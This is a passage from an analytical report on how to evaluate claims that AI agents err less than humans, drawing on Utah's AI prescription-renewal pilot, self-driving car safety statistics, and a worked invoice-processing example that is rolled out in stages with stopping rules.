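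These results are encouraging but don't yet compare error rates. The 97% figure is generous because a renewal counts as appropriate if either physician approves it. If each physician independently had a 50% chance of approving a doubtful renewal, it would pass 75% of the time. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. They also judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered, so they could easily miss a problem its questions didn't cover. Nobody measured how often doctors make mistakes on ordinary renewals, which a blind audit of doctors' renewals alongside the software's would do.

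About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when a user deliberately tried to mislead the software.

### What the doctors objected to

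In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the trial to be suspended immediately. It complained that it had learned of the programme only after the launch, and argued that every refill requires a new judgement about doses, side effects and whether the drug still works. The American College of Physicians also objected to any plan for software to approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time.

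The state declined to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good answer for the first phase, but it doesn't address the later phases, where the doctors' objection applies.

Both sides were also arguing about which human practice the software should be compared with. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the software should have to see a patient's full medical record, and notes that many ordinary renewals happen without one. Doctors approve refill requests in batches, telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and Utah's pharmacists can give an emergency refill from the dispensing record alone. Requiring the full record would therefore hold the software to a standard that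 many people don't meet. The memo also concedes, however, that pharmacists may know the patient, that emergency doctors can examine the patient, and that an up-to-date record matters most in long-term illness. The comparison fairly describes current practice, but it is a weaker reason to accept the same gaps in a new system that could repeat them for thousands of patients.

The memo's most useful idea is to decide by type of drug. It proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For blood thinners, the software would have to include questions about signs of bleeding and pass any positive answer to a physician, and the patient would have to see a physician after about 90 days. The memo leaves most of the other drugs under the existing rules. This makes much more sense than a single decision on all "prescription renewals", because a mistake with a blood thinner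 can do much more harm than one with an allergy tablet.

Seven months after the launch, the trial was still in its first phase. Fierce Healthcare also reports that the company will check 10% of cases in the second phase, whereas under the agreement doctors review all of them. If doctors checked 100 patients and found nothing wrong, the dangerous-renewal rate could still be as high as 3%, compared with 0.3% if they checked 1,000.

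### Release early or wait

If a machine is better than people, every month of delay in deploying it does harm. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, makes the best-known version of this argument. It compares releasing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The comparison covers hundreds of possible futures, which vary in how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve. Early release saved more lives in the short run in nearly all of these futures. Waiting never saved significantly more in the long run, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

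The argument works only if somebody knows that the cars are 10% safer. By the formula Kalra and Susan Paddock used a year earlier, demonstrating a 10% reduction in deaths would take about 51 billion miles, or 1.5% of a year's driving in the United States. Only a very large fleet already on the road could supply that evidence. So a regulator who approves a car because its developer believes it is slightly safer may be approving one that is slightly more dangerous.

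Early release could also lead to more deaths if it provoked a backlash. If self-driving cars that are 10% safer than human drivers took over a tenth of US driving, they would prevent about 390 of the roughly 39,000 road deaths each year, or nearly 2,000 over five years. Cars that are 75% safer would prevent about 2,925 a year on the same share of driving. If public anger at the early cars delayed the safer ones by eight months, the delay would lead to about as many deaths as the early cars had prevented in five years.

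Public anger is quite likely, because people say they want machines to be much safer than human drivers. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) reports a survey of 499 people in China about acceptable levels of traffic risk. Their answers implied that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be tolerable. Half the respondents wanted the risk to be about a hundredth of its present level. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found similarly extreme demands in three studies with 4,566 participants. They attribute these demands partly to distrust of algorithms and partly to most people's belief that they drive better than average.

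These surveys are better evidence about politics than about what the standard should be. People answering a questionnaire give up nothing by demanding more safety, and many of them might still take a driverless taxi. Demonstrating a death rate one hundredth of the present one would take at least 25 billion miles, more than a century of driving at Waymo's current pace. The lower demand, four to five times as safe, is realistic because it means 75–80% less risk, and Waymo already has 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

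The total can also fall while harm shifts from one group to another. Driverless cars can injure pedestrians, who, unlike passengers, never agreed to the risk. Waymo's results are reassuring on this point, with 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. Utah's patients must acknowledge that they are dealing with AI and can ask for a doctor at any time. The invoice desk's suppliers have no such choice, and some would be paid later so that another company could save on staff.

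People harmed by a machine will also want to know who is responsible, and a low average error rate doesn't settle that. Chen and Shladover describe a proposal by the safety researcher Philip Koopman to hold a self-driving car's maker liable whenever an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have avoided the harm, but they say it's unclear how anyone would judge this in practice. In Utah, Doctronic's terms of service said that the company couldn't be held liable for malpractice and limited each claim to $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The state's memo proposed removing the malpractice waiver and lifting the limit for renewals. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that the courts haven't yet worked out who is responsible. If a company won't accept liability for its agent's errors, others have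 good reason to doubt its claim that the errors are rare.

The case for releasing early is therefore strong when the advantage is large and well established, as with Waymo's injury crashes, and weak when the supposed advantage is too small to measure. Utah officials and Doctronic make a similar argument about patients who go without medicine, a problem that some estimates link to 125,000 US deaths a year. But this figure covers every reason for missing a dose, including cost, and nobody has yet shown how many lapses the software prevents.

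### Four stages

A company doesn't have to choose between releasing an agent everywhere and waiting for certainty. It can give the agent more authority in stages, with the evidence for each stage coming from the one before. For routine invoices, a plan might look like this:

| Stage | Evidence needed to begin | Stop if | Most that one fault can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running: the agent processes copies, and only the clerks' versions go to the bank | Written definitions of errors, their costs and the margin | The agent fails the margin test after 19,000 invoices | No wrong payments |
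| Reviewed work: a clerk approves every payment | The agent has passed the margin test | The agent proposes five severe errors within 20,000 invoices | $30,000 |
| Limited autonomy: the agent pays 5% of routine invoices alone | Staff have tried to exceed the bank's limit and failed | A severe error has a cause that could recur | $30,000 |
| Expansion: the agent pays 25%, then 95% | Audits at the previous stage are still within the margin | Audits fall outside the margin, or one cause affects several suppliers | $300,000 |

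The loss limit is three times the bank's daily cap on payments to new accounts. The cap is $10,000 at first and $100,000 later, so the limit rises from $30,000 to $300,000.

Shadow running takes less extra work than it might seem, because the clerks have to process the invoices anyway, and 19,000 routine ones arrive in less than four months. If a clerk and the agent enter the same account, amount, date and tax code, both are right or both are wrong, so that invoice can't affect the difference between their error counts. Graders need to check only the invoices on which the two disagree, probably a few hundred, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate each error rate. After a change of model, one copy of the new version could process the same 19,000 invoices in about a week.

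When the agent does live work under human review, the company sees outcomes that shadow running can't produce, such as angry replies and rejected payments. The company can also plant errors to measure how many the reviewers catch.

The stopping rule for severe errors has to allow for chance. At the clerks' estimated rate, 20,000 invoices would produce two severe errors on average. An agent as good as the clerks would reach five about 5% of the time, and one with three times their rate would do so about 71% of the time. The rule would therefore miss the worse agent about 29% of the time, so each stage also needs a loss limit. The company should still pause after every severe error to look for a cause that other copies of the agent share.

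Utah's phases follow a similar order, but they advance after a fixed number of patients. That number determines how much evidence the state will have, and the state still needs to decide what result would be good enough. A company also shouldn't expand faster than it can audit. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Mello has also warned of "scope creep", in which vendors expand or change a tool after its approval without the same scrutiny. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, accepts that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers at their present scale, but says that the federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

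### The invoice desk's decision

The verdict on the agent has changed with almost every correction:

| Correction | Agent compared with the clerks | What a manager might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| None (the raw logs) | 91% more errors | Cancel the project |
| Errors missing from the logs | 24% fewer errors | Replace the clerks |
| The same mix of invoices | 29% more errors | Keep the clerks |
| The cost of each error | 57% lower loss | Replace the clerks |
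| Luck in the rarest errors | Difference in severe errors unproven (4 against 10) | Collect more data |
| Failures that strike many invoices at once | Advantage gone above a 1.9% yearly chance of a $20 million loss | Limit payments first |

The last three rows should be read together. If the agent's low number of severe errors was luck and its true rate equals the clerks', its yearly advantage shrinks from $375,800 to $75,800. A 0.4% yearly chance of the $20 million loss would then be enough to erase it. The data are also consistent with a severe error rate 40% above the clerks', which would make the agent's loss 19% higher than theirs. The bank's limit matters more to the decision than any further analysis of the pilot, because it caps the loss from one bad template at $300,000. With that cap, it would take a yearly chance of about 25% to erase even the smaller advantage of $75,800.

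For routine invoices, the company should begin the four stages now. The agent would save 6,000 hours a year, but it makes slightly more errors than the clerks and has narrowly missed the margin on the data so far. It isn't ready to pay invoices alone, but four months of shadow running will probably show whether its error rate is close enough to the clerks'. Even after the last stage, the clerks should keep processing a random 5% of routine invoices to provide a current human baseline.

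The clerks should keep processing the exceptions. The agent gets 6% wrong and the clerks 4%, and the interval for the difference runs from 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, so the agent is almost certainly worse. It could still be useful as a second opinion. In the test where both processed the same 2,000 exceptions, the agent was right on 30 of the 80 that the clerks got wrong, and wrong on 70 that they got right. If a second clerk looked at every disagreement, the desk would spend about 530 hours a year rechecking about 2,000 of its 40,000 exceptions, and could correct 600 of the clerks' 1,600 errors.

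If the agent paid routine invoices and gave second opinions on exceptions, the desk would make about 1,720 errors a year instead of 2,200, a 22% reduction, even though the agent is worse than the clerks at both kinds of work. This estimate assumes that the second clerk settles each disagreement correctly. A clerk who always trusted the agent would introduce 70 new errors for every 30 removed.

The company most needs to know whether the agent's four severe errors were on routine invoices or exceptions, and it can look that up in an afternoon. If all four were on exceptions, the agent made none in 90,000 routine invoices, and its severe error rate on them is probably below 3.3 per 100,000. If all four were on routine invoices, the rate could be as high as 11 per 100,000, and the company should keep requiring a clerk to approve large payments for longer. It also needs the clerks' severe errors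 by class, the average cost of an error in each class, and the share of the agent's errors that reviewers catch. The $512 used to set the margin is an average over both classes, so if errors on routine invoices cost more, the margin has to shrink.

### A form for published claims

Anyone who publishes a claim that an AI agent makes fewer errors than people should be able to fill in the form below. Waymo could complete most of it from what it has already published. Utah's published results would leave the human error rate and the margin blank. The right-hand column gives the invoice desk's answers for routine invoices:

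| Item | Invoice desk |
|---|---|
| Decision that the claim is meant to support | Whether the agent should pay routine invoices without a clerk's approval |
| Exact system and supervision | Pilot version of the model, instructions and tools; staff checked every payment |
| Human comparator | All ten clerks, under their usual conditions |
| Work included and left out | Routine invoices only; exceptions judged separately |
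| What counts as an error, and who decided | Written definitions; graders who didn't know who had processed each invoice |
| Share of errors that each record contains | Clerks' log 40%, agent's log 100% |
| Errors and exposure on each side | Clerks 60 in 6,000; agent 108 in 9,000 |
| Difference, with its range | 0.2 percentage points more errors (−0.14 to 0.54) |
| Type of claim, margin and date fixed | Not much worse; 0.5 points; fixed before shadow running |
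| Severe errors on each side | Agent 4 and clerks 10 per 100,000 invoices of both classes; not yet split by class |
| Cost of each kind of error, and who set it | $20, $500 and $50,000; finance department, after asking suppliers |
| Largest loss from a single fault | $20 million without a payment limit; $300,000 with one |
| Who ran the comparison, and what they gain | The company, which would save 6,000 hours of work a year |
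| What would make the result out of date | A new model, instruction or tool; a new kind of invoice; less supervision |
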